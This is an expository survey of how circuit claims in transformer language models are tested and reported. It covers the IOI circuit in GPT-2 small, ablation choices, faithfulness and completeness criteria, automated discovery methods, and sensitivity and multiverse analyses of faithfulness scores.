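# Robust reporting and statistical tests for circuit claims in neural networks

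## What does a circuit claim say, and how is it scored?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithms a trained neural network runs by studying and altering its internal parts. Much of their work results in circuit claims. A circuit claim is the claim that a small part of a network, called a circuit, carries out a particular task, such as completing a sentence with the right name or making a verb agree with its subject. If the claim is true, the network should still perform the task after researchers disable everything outside the circuit. They measure how much of the performance remains and offer that score as evidence for the claim.

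### A transformer as a graph

Most of the circuits discussed here come from transformers, the type of network used in current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. An attention head moves information from one position to another, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer transforms the information at each position separately. Each component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which all later components take as input. The model converts the final total into logits, one score per token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

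Every component only adds to the total, so the input of any component is the sum of the outputs of those before it. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) use attention heads and MLP layers as the nodes, together with input nodes for the tokens and output nodes for the logits. An edge carries the output of one component to the input of a later one. GPT-2 small, the field's standard test model with 117 million parameters, has only 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, but Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) report 32,491 edges in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. There are so many because every component connects to all the layers after it, and each head has three separate inputs (its query, key and value).

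A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the logits. Its complement is the rest of the network. Some researchers specify a circuit as a list of nodes and others as a list of edges. An edge list is more specific because it can keep one head's connection to another while cutting its other connections.

### The IOI circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model is the one that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. The task is to name the recipient in a sentence with two people. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

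A clean prompt is a sentence that poses the task. A corrupted prompt is a near copy, changed so that the original answer no longer follows. Wang and colleagues use ABC prompts, which fill the same templates with three unrelated names ("When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to"). This keeps the grammar but removes the repeated name that indicated the answer. Hanna and colleagues instead change only the second "John" to a third name.

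The usual measure of performance is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 examples. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

According to Wang and colleagues, the model solves the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. At the second "John", duplicate token heads read from the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) move that signal to the end of the sentence, where it causes the name mover heads to read less from "John". The name mover heads then read mostly from "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Previous token heads and induction heads provide a second way to detect the repetition. Two negative name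 mover heads make the correct answer less likely, possibly because lower confidence reduces the penalty for a mistake. Eight backup name mover heads take over the copying when researchers disable the ordinary name movers. The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups and includes 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

Wang and colleagues' circuit claim covers only attention heads. They left the MLP layers running when they tested the circuit, even though the model cannot do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are turned off.

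### Running a circuit on its own

A subgraph is not yet a model that one can run. If an edge is missing, the component at its far end still expects an input, and somebody has to decide what that input will be. Putting in a substitute value, so as to remove the information that the original activation carried, is an ablation. To run a circuit alone, researchers ablate its complement. With edges and corrupted prompts, the procedure goes as follows:

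1. Run the full model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of every component.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, but assemble each component's input by hand. Along an edge in the circuit, pass on what the earlier component has produced in the current run. Along any other edge, pass on the stored output from the corrupted prompt.
3. Carry on to the logits and read off the logit difference.
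4. Divide it by the logit difference of the full model on the clean prompt.

Hanna and colleagues write step 2 as a formula. Let $z_u$ be the output of component $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt, and $i_{uv}$ equal to 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. The input to $v$ is then

$$\sum_{u} \left( i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \right).$$

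This is the ordinary model on the clean prompt when the circuit contains all edges, and the ordinary model on the corrupted prompt when it contains none. $z_u$ may differ from $u$'s activation in an ordinary clean run, because $u$ may have received some corrupted inputs.

The steps above use resample ablation, which replaces an activation with one from a different prompt. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, and mean ablation with an average over a set of prompts. Zero is the simplest choice but an arbitrary one, because later components may depend on the activation's usual average level. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation instead. For each template, they averaged activations over ABC prompts, which removes what varies between those prompts (which name a head is passing on) and keeps what is constant (that it is passing on a name at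 all). Averaging over ordinary IOI prompts would have removed too little, because they all repeat a name and the average would preserve that fact. An advantage of resample ablation is that the component really does produce the substitute value on some prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that the same circuit can score very differently under different ablations.

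The result of step 4 is the share of the logit difference recovered. At 100% the circuit matches the full model. A score can also exceed 100%, or fall below zero if the circuit prefers the wrong name. A common variant first subtracts a floor. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

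where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full network and $\varnothing$ the network with every component ablated. If the fully ablated network scores zero, this equals the simple ratio. If it still had a logit difference of 1, say, then a circuit at 3.10 against a full model at 3.56 would drop from 87% to 82%.

Wang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues instead measure the gap between circuit and model, so lower is better, and a "faithfulness of 0.1" may be very good or very bad depending on the definition. Mueller and colleagues also point out that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two aims, finding the parts that help performance and finding every part that affects it. These aims can conflict. When Wang and colleagues knocked both negative name movers out of the IOI circuit, its logit difference rose to 4.07, above that of the full model, so the smaller circuit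 did the task better but was a less accurate account of what GPT-2 small does.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit against three criteria, and most later proposals build on them. All three criteria use $F$, the average logit difference of the model $M$ or the circuit $C$ after some set of heads has been removed.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the model's. The gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$ was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56. Miller and colleagues report the same result as a logit difference recovery of 87%, obtained by mean-ablating nodes at specific token positions.

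This was not enough for Wang and colleagues, because of the backup heads. After they knocked out all three ordinary name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which suffices for the task. A researcher who finds one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score and miss half the mechanism. Completeness is meant to catch this. It requires the circuit and the model to stay alike under damage: for every set of heads $K$ within the circuit, the incompleteness score

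$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. In the example, take $K$ to be the circuit that the researcher found. Nothing is left of the proposed explanation, while the model carries on with its spare, and the score is large.

With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets $K$, too many to try, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. They drew sets at random, removed whole groups of heads, and ran a greedy search that built up $K$ one head at a time. At each step, the search picked the head that made the score largest from a random handful of candidates. Random sets and whole groups gave small scores, but the greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). These sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not say what they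 had in common. They acknowledge that the circuit passes the easier completeness checks but fails the hardest one.

Minimality asks whether the circuit is free of parts it does not need. Removing one head at a time would be too crude a test, since a redundant head can look useless while its twin is still at work. Wang and colleagues instead required that for every head $v$ there be some set $K$ of other heads whose removal reveals $v$'s contribution, so that

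$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. With the three other S-inhibition heads gone, for instance, removing head 8.10 (layer 8, head 10) lowers the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head in the circuit reached at least 1% of the original logit difference for some $K$. That is a low bar, and the researchers chose the sets. Two of the backup name movers cleared it with a change from 0.45 to 0.41, after all the other name movers, backups included, and the negative heads had gone.

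Wang and colleagues also compared their circuit with a naive one, which left out the backup and negative name movers and some of the weaker heads. The naive circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.1, no worse than the full circuit's. Only the completeness checks distinguished the two circuits, and one of those checks, a greedy search, found sets with similarly poor completeness scores for both. Shi and colleagues have since turned related criteria into formal statistical tests.

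### From manual search to automated discovery

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. They started at the logits and looked for heads whose direct effect on the output mattered, then for heads that influenced those, and so on back towards the input, inspecting what each head read and wrote. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a general workflow in which researchers pick a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, decide how finely to divide the network, and ablate repeatedly until they have removed what the task does not need. Circuit discovery algorithms automate this last step. They produce a set of components or edges, and a person still has to work out what each part does.

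Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC, starts from the full graph and works back from the output, testing one edge at a time. It ablates each edge using activations from corrupted prompts and measures how much this increases the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the output distribution and that of the full model. KL divergence is zero when two distributions agree. If the increase is smaller than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC removes the edge permanently; otherwise it keeps the edge. A higher $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. On a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a year with a later one, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had also found. The user chooses the order in which ACDC visits edges, and this order affected the result in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments.

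Every trial removal costs a run of the model, which becomes expensive in large networks. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) presented in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates the effects of all edges together from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass yields gradients, which say how fast the loss $L$ (for instance, minus the logit difference) changes as each component's input changes. For the edge from $u$ to $v$, EAP multiplies the gradient by the change that an ablation would make:

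$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L.$$

It averages this over prompt pairs, ranks the edges by absolute size and keeps the top $k$.

This approximation assumes that the loss changes linearly between the clean and the corrupted activation, which it usually doesn't. In a small model, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relation between EAP's estimates and the effects of actually ablating each edge ($R^2 = 0.27$), although EAP still did better overall than ACDC at recovering circuits that people had found by hand. EAP also gives an edge a score of zero whenever the gradient is zero, even if ablating the edge would change the output a lot. To address this, Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input, five in their experiments. A version of EAP-IG did best on average in the MIB comparison,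 and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) still calls it the state of the art. But all these gradient methods score each edge as if it alone were ablated, while testing a circuit involves ablating thousands of edges at once. This may partly explain why even exact one-edge-at-a-time ablation did not always produce the best circuits in MIB.

### Uncertainty about the score and uncertainty about the circuit

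Even when a circuit is fixed, for example as a set of 26 heads, its score is an average over the prompts the researchers happened to use, and another batch would give a somewhat different figure. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) states the problem in general form. Each randomly drawn pair of an input and an intervention has a score, and the expected value of that score over all such pairs is the estimand, the exact population quantity that the reported number is meant to estimate. The remaining question is how far off the estimate may be.

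The circuit itself may also depend on the sample. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe discovery as a chain of steps: score each edge on each pair of prompts, average the scores over the dataset, and apply a selection rule with its own settings, such as a threshold. In their notation,

$$C = \mathcal{A}\left(\{\hat{S}(e)\}, \Lambda\right),$$

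where $\hat{S}(e)$ is the average score of edge $e$, $\mathcal{A}$ the selection rule and $\Lambda$ its settings. Since selection is all or nothing, a slight shift in the averages can push many edges over the threshold or under it, and a different sample or setting may then return a different circuit.

Either kind of uncertainty can occur without the other. Two searches might return circuits that share few edges but both consistently score 85%, and a search might return the same circuit every time although its score varies widely from prompt to prompt. Wu and colleagues therefore use separate terms for changes in the circuit when the prompts are redrawn or rephrased and for variation in a fixed circuit's score across prompts. The remedies also differ. Méloux and colleagues observe that the tests of Shi and colleagues apply only to a circuit that somebody has already chosen. Even a very narrow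 confidence interval around the 87% for the IOI circuit would not show whether the same search, on fresh sentences, would have found the same 26 heads.

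## How much does a faithfulness score depend on how it is measured?

Wang and colleagues measured a faithfulness score of 87% for the IOI circuit by mean-ablating heads at specific token positions, but other procedures would have been just as reasonable. Miller and colleagues tried several of them on the same circuit and got very different scores, some well above 100%. The 87% therefore depends on both the circuit and the procedure, and the score alone does not show how much is due to each.

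### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues describe any ablation test of a circuit by six choices:

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Granularity (how finely to divide the model) | Whole layers; heads and MLP layers; separate query, key and value inputs; neurons or smaller units |
| Component (what to cut) | Nodes; edges; whole paths from input to output |
| Value (what to put in) | Zero; noise; mean; resample |
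| Token positions (where to cut) | Every position; only specific positions |
| Direction | Damage a clean run; repair a corrupted run with clean activations |
| Set (what to change) | The circuit; its complement |

Ablating a node changes the input of every later component, while ablating an edge changes the input of only one. Ablating whole paths is even more precise, but often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

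The result expected of a good circuit depends on whether researchers damage or restore activations, and on which components they change. If they damage the complement (the components outside the circuit) in a clean run, performance should survive. If they damage the circuit, performance should collapse. If they start from a corrupted run and restore the circuit's clean activations, performance should return. Researchers have tested faithfulness both by damaging the complement and by restoring the circuit, but the two tests are not equivalent. A restored head sends its clean output to all later components, including those the circuit does not connect it to, so more of the clean signal gets through than the circuit claim allows.

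Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two agreed on all six choices. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated nodes, while Conmy and colleagues resample-ablated edges at all positions. Heimersheim and Janiak, who in 2023 described a circuit that completes Python docstrings (the comments that document a function), worked in the opposite direction, restoring clean activations in a corrupted run. The scores these three studies reported for their circuits are therefore not comparable.

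### The IOI circuit under other procedures

Wang and colleagues specified which heads connect to which, but tested the circuit by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores were substantially higher. Resample ablation with ABC prompts gave lower scores than mean ablation. This difference was statistically significant for nodes (p = 0.00001 on a t-test) but not for edges. Ablating at every token position, rather than only at those outside the circuit's specification, consistently lowered the scores.

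Edge ablation at specific positions comes closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed, and it gave a median score well over 100%. At such a score, the circuit's output favors the correct name more strongly than GPT-2 small's does, so either the rest of the model normally weakens this effect or the ablation inflates it. Miller and colleagues believe that scores above 100% or below zero would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in their circuit, and might have led them to include different edges.

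Scores depended on the prompts too. They were systematically higher for IOI prompts that mention the giver first ("John and Mary ... John", called BABA) than for those that mention the recipient first ("Mary and John ... John", called ABBA). They also rose steadily with the number of ABC prompts used to compute the averages for mean ablation. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template. An average over so few prompts still partly reflects the particular names in them, so at least part of this effect is estimation error, which a larger set would reduce.

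Even the arithmetic of the final percentage leaves a choice. Wang and colleagues first averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the model's, which gives a ratio of means. One can also compute a percentage for each prompt and average those, which gives a mean of ratios. Take two invented prompts on which the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Then

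$$\frac{(3+2)/2}{(4+1)/2} = 100\%, \qquad \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3}{4} + \frac{2}{1}\right) = 137.5\%.$$

The ratio of means is a weighted average of the two percentages (75% and 200%), with weights proportional to the full model's logit differences, here 0.8 and 0.2. The mean of ratios weights every prompt equally, so a prompt where the full model's logit difference is close to zero can dominate it. For example, if the full model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the ratio is 10,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, and on the IOI prompts the mean of ratios was substantially higher than the ratio of means.

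The ratio of means, by contrast, can hide errors on individual prompts. In the example, it is 100% even though the circuit matches the model on neither prompt, because an undershoot on one cancels an overshoot on the other. Something similar happens in the real circuit, where the interquartile range of the per-prompt scores, which covers the middle half of the prompts, was up to 50 percentage points wide. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and they advise researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

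The same authors found similar problems in two other circuits. With edge ablation, the docstring circuit did much better under mean than under resample ablation, so Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted it more or less depending on a choice they had no strong reason to make either way. The other circuit comes from Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Under resample ablation it scored 0%, below the 33% expected from guessing. The corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, so the ablation not only removes the right answer but also supplies evidence for a wrong one. (The researchers who proposed this circuit wanted to locate where the recall happens, not to isolate a complete circuit, so the score does not refute them.)

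### The ablation as part of the task

These results could mean that some of the procedures measure different things, or that faithfulness scores are unreliable. A case in which the correct answer is known supports the first explanation. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so we know which algorithm the network runs. In one Tracr model, X-Proportion, the output at each position is the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4.

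The model has two layers with one head each, but the program uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's head. An edge runs from the input directly to that head, which uses only the token positions from it. Whether this edge counts as part of the circuit depends on the ablation method. Zero ablation destroys the position information and the model fails, so the edge is included. Resample ablation substitutes an activation from another prompt, where the first token is also in position one, the second in position two, and so on. The position information is therefore unchanged, as is the output, so the edge is excluded.

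Conmy and colleagues tested three discovery algorithms on this model, using the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer. All three algorithms used resample ablation or an approximation to it, and none fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues changed the correct answer to the resample-ablation circuit and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges. All three then perfectly recovered this circuit and that of a second Tracr model, which reverses a sequence. The algorithms had seemed to fail because they and the original correct answer relied on different definitions of the task.

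The same distinction applies to IOI. Mean and resample ablation with ABC prompts keep the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Zero ablation also removes that information, so the circuit must include the parts that supply it. Scores from the two approaches can therefore differ without either being wrong. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for those who only want to know how the model picks the right name.

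This does not explain all of the variation. Mean and resample ablation preserve roughly the same information about the IOI task but gave different scores. Changing the number of prompts in an average does not change the task.

### Which choices the claim settles

A precise claim leaves researchers fewer choices about how to test it. If it lists edges, they should ablate edges, and if it names token positions, they should ablate at those positions. Miller and colleagues regard these two points as settled. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They then compared a test that kept only the edges selected by the search with a looser test that kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points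 higher in the looser test. If a list of edges scores well only in the looser test, the result does not support a claim about those specific edges.

The choice of which components to ablate also depends on the claim. Researchers have to ablate everything outside the circuit to show that it suffices for the task, and the circuit itself to show that the model needs it. Whether zero is a suitable replacement value depends on whether the task includes the information common to all prompts, and researchers can state in advance whether it does.

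Few circuit claims are specific enough to determine whether to use mean or resample ablation, and both have drawbacks. Resample ablation swaps in activations from a different prompt, which are realistic but may point to a different answer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason that activations from an alternative input lowered accuracy more than zeros or means did. Mean ablation uses an average, which may be a value that no prompt produces. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges this objection and two others: mean ablation can affect performance unpredictably, and it removes variation that the model may rely on. The study still uses mean ablation, partly because it leads to much more complete circuits than activation patching, another name for resample ablation.

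Researchers also have to choose the corrupted prompts, the performance metric and the way of averaging. Some of these choices may matter less than others. In the protein model ESM-3, *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) found that the type of corrupted sequence affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it revealed, and that even compact circuits stayed faithful when tested with other types of corrupted sequence.

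### Attempts to settle the rest

Before Miller and colleagues, researchers usually responded to this choice of methods by looking for the best one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) studied a simpler operation, in which researchers restore one component's clean activation in a corrupted run and measure how much performance returns. The paper compared two ways to corrupt a prompt: adding random noise to the embeddings (initial vectors) of key tokens, or swapping those tokens for similar ones.

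Noise disrupted more than the information it was meant to remove. On clean IOI prompts, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. After a token swap, they attended to the other name in the same way, as expected, but after noise they split their attention between the two names (26% and 21%). Zhang and Nanda therefore recommended token swaps. They also recommended the logit difference over probability, because a probability cannot fall below zero. If corruption has already reduced the correct name's probability to 3%, a head that lowers it further can change it by at most 3 percentage points. One of the two negative name movers went undetected for this reason.

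Both recommendations are still sensible, but neither covers which tokens to swap. Changing the second mention of the giver missed most of the name movers, while changing the first two names revealed all three with almost every technique. Zhang and Nanda suggested trying several token swaps where the task allows it.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried to remove the choice of value altogether. They start from the question of how well the model could have done without a certain component. An ablation can hurt performance in two ways, which they call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of what the component knew about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by the substitute itself, for example when an activation from a sentence about Gary and Nora suggests to later heads that Gary is in the present sentence. Only deletion measures the component's importance.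 To reduce spoofing as far as possible, they replace the activation with the constant $a^*$ that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D}}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big).$$

Here $X$ is a prompt from the task distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $M(X)$ is the model's ordinary output, $M_A(X,a)$ is its output with component $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance between the two outputs, such as KL divergence. A constant contains no information about the individual prompt, so fixing $A$ at a constant removes all the information $A$ carried about that prompt. The best constant has the lowest expected loss of any substitute chosen independently of the prompt, because a random substitute's expected loss is an average over the losses of fixed values, and the best fixed value does at least as well as that average.

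For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resample ablation. By Li and Janson's reasoning, most of the damage measured by the older methods was spoofing. For whole circuits with 1,000 edges, the best circuits they found under optimal ablation had a 62% lower loss than the best under mean ablation and an 88% lower loss than the best under resample ablation.

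Optimal ablation gives a lower loss by definition, so the lower loss alone is not evidence for the method. Li and Janson offer a separate argument based on the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. Under optimal ablation, this circuit was close to the best possible for its size, and an optimised circuit could reduce the loss by only 29%. Under the other ablations, circuits with fewer edges reduced the loss by 84–85%. If the manual circuit contains the important parts, it should score well on a good measure, and it did so only under optimal ablation. But this argument assumes that the manual circuit is right, which is what a faithfulness score is supposed to test.

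Optimal ablation also requires researchers to train the constants by gradient descent. The best constants depend on which other components are ablated, so each candidate circuit needs its own set. This rules out using ACDC or EAP to search for circuits under this measure. Researchers are still free to choose the prompts and the loss function. Because a constant can preserve what all prompts have in common, optimal ablation on IOI helps explain why the model predicts one name rather than another, but not why it predicts a name at all.

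### Larger models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have checked individual choices on larger models, mostly the ablation value, and they seem at first to disagree. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed circuits of heads and MLP layers from five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and measured the drop in accuracy on six tasks. Results under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.90 to 0.97, and the study's conclusions about these circuits held under both. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports a similar check on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In all four domains tested, removing the neurons associated with a domain hurt performance in that domain more than removing those associated with another, whether the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with zeros, means or activations from an alternative input. *Function Induction and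 Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples to give sums that are one too high, and found that removing certain heads restored ordinary addition in every case under three ablations.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that a circuit's faithfulness score can depend heavily on the ablation method. The study tested circuits with resample ablation, then repeated the test with mean ablation. Under mean ablation, a docstring circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92, but docstring circuits in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-1B fell to 0.00.

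These results may differ because the studies ablated different parts of the model. The three reassuring studies removed a selected group of components and left the rest of the model running. A faithfulness test keeps the circuit and replaces the rest with substitute values, which can be almost the entire model. *Circuit Condensation* found that circuits that withstood a change of ablation method generally kept most of the graph, and suggests that sensitivity to the method grows with the number of ablated edges. If so, a stable result from knocking out a circuit is weak evidence that its faithfulness score is stable.

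*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports very different results from these two tests under zero ablation in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The model retained 70% of its accuracy when only a comparison group of heads labelled "near-zero" was kept, and for several languages this group did better than the circuit. Yet the model lost less than 6% of its accuracy when these heads were removed. The study attributes such scores to redundancy, or to the removal of other heads that had been interfering, and used zero ablation only as a secondary check.

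### Reporting the whole grid

If there is no good reason to prefer one procedure, researchers can run a sensitivity analysis. They fix the choices that the claim determines, list the defensible options for each remaining choice, test every combination and publish all the scores. They then narrow the claim to what holds in every combination. Suppose a circuit scores between 84% and 91% in every setting with mean ablation, but between 35% and 60% with resample ablation. The researchers would then have to qualify the claim that the circuit performs the task, saying that it does so when the rest of the model has typical activations but often fails when those activations come from a conflicting prompt.

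A comparison between methods can hold even when their individual scores change with the ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes a way of finding backup heads in GPT-2 small and tests it with four kinds of substitute activation. It scores each method by the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. This probability ranged from 0.94 to 0.97 for the new method and from 0.60 to 0.75 for ablating one head at a time. The new method scored higher in all four cases, though the size of its advantage varied. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) includes a comparable "operator audit", which measures the effect of a fixed set of heads by removing them and by patching in both directions.

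Such grids have become easier to run. Miller and colleagues released AutoCircuit, a software library that supports zero, mean and resample ablation of edges and several discovery algorithms. AutoCircuit ran ACDC much faster than the original code did on a small two-layer model.

Statisticians have a more developed version of this idea, called multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016. It repeats an analysis on every dataset that reasonable data-processing choices could produce. Researchers now use the term for other analytic choices too. They often show the results as a specification curve, which Simonsohn and colleagues described in 2020. The curve plots all the estimates in order of size, with marks underneath to show which options produced each one. The number of combinations grows quickly, and a worked example from social science in *Making Uncertainty Visible*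 (2026) has 960. *IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes an estimate-centric reading, which focuses on the estimates themselves, from a specification-centric one, which focuses on the choices that led to them. According to *IPMAN*, scholars tend to favour the second, but the usual plots do not support it well.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied the method to circuits. Using AutoCircuit on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Mahale varied the discovery method, ablation, corrupted prompts, metric, size threshold, prompt wording and random seed, with every option taken from published code. The plan, registered in advance, had 18,480 combinations. One discovery method crashed, which left 15,840, and only 7,561 of these yielded a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind that a company might file under the EU's AI Act, saying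 which layers matter most and how many components are involved. The main result is the flip rate, the probability that two different combinations lead to different statements:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c (n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)},$$

where $N$ is the number of combinations and $n_c$ the number that led to statement $c$. It came to 73%. The most common statement, with a 41% share, attributed the task to many components, mainly in early layers. The runner-up, with 28%, attributed it to a few components, mainly in late layers.

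No single choice was responsible for the flips. The flip rate was still 59% among combinations with the same metric and 70% among those with the same ablation. The seed, which determined the sample of prompts, made almost no difference. The differences between ablations that Miller and colleagues attribute to different task definitions can therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement.

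The 73% flip rate nevertheless overstates how much the circuits disagree about where the task is carried out. Much of it comes from circuit size, which the threshold rule determined. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statements, the flip rate fell to 27%. The threshold rule also discarded 78% of the combinations with one metric and fewer than 1% of those with another, which left a lopsided mix. More generally, a grid is not a random sample of what analysts do, and adding or dropping options would change its flip rate. The flip rate is therefore not the probability that two real analysts would disagree, so Mahale computes no p-values across the grid. The study covers one model and one task, and when it appeared in August 2026, a registered repetition on Pythia-160m had not yet been run.

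## What does a curve over circuit size show that a single score does not?

Circuit size accounted for much of the disagreement in Mahale's grid. Any discovery method that ranks edges leaves the analyst to choose the circuit's size, and the score depends on that choice. The full model counts as a circuit that contains every edge, and it is perfectly faithful but explains nothing. A score of 85% therefore means little unless the reader knows how much of the network the circuit includes. If one method finds better small circuits and another finds better large ones, the chosen size also determines which method scores higher.

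Researchers can avoid picking a size by measuring faithfulness at many sizes and plotting the results as a faithfulness curve.

### From a ranking to a curve

Each point on the curve is a normalised faithfulness score $f$, the share of the gap between the empty circuit (the model with everything ablated) and the full model that the circuit recovers. To draw the curve, researchers rank all edges by estimated importance, keep the top 0.1%, ablate everything else and compute $f$. They then add lower-ranked edges and repeat until the circuit is the whole model. The empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1 by definition, so the two ends of the curve carry no information. Between them, the curve can rise above 1, fall below 0 or drop as researchers add edges.

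A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the empty circuit, which may favour one of the answers. Under resample ablation, the empty circuit behaves like the model on the corrupted prompt, so if that prompt has a different answer, the empty circuit will favour it. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the empty circuit has one of −4. A circuit with a logit difference of 0, which favours neither answer, then has a faithfulness of 50%.

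Researchers also choose the order in which edges enter the circuit. Ranking edges by signed value adds the most helpful first and the harmful ones last, while ranking by magnitude lets strongly harmful edges in early. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders on attention heads with three scoring methods, and signed values gave higher average faithfulness each time. Some researchers do not follow the ranking strictly. Hanna and colleagues, for example, build each circuit with a greedy algorithm and prune it before scoring it.

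### Faithfulness and completeness curves

In an early example, *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) varied the threshold for including a feature in a circuit and plotted faithfulness at each setting, for four variants of subject-verb agreement. These features are much smaller parts than attention heads. They come from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few active features, which crowdworkers found much easier to interpret than neurons. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance.

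An autoencoder does not reproduce activations exactly, so these circuits also contain error nodes for whatever the features miss. One error node can hold far more information than one neuron, which would make it unfair to compare feature circuits with neuron circuits. Marks and colleagues therefore also drew curves without the error nodes.

They also plotted completeness, which they measured as the faithfulness of the complement. If the circuit holds everything relevant to the task, the rest of the model should recover nothing. *RelP* (2025), which uses the same pair of curves to test a faster discovery method, gives the ideal as a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness score of 0. (A low completeness score is therefore good.)

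This is a special case of the completeness test that Wang and colleagues used. Their test removes a set of heads $K$ from both the circuit and the model and compares what is left. If $K$ is the entire circuit, the comparison is between the empty circuit and the complement, and on the normalised scale the gap is

$$|f(\varnothing) - f(M \setminus C)| = |f(M \setminus C)|.$$

The completeness curve would show that a model has two identical circuits, because the complement of either one would still score 1. But it leaves out all the smaller sets $K$, including the ones on which the IOI circuit did badly.

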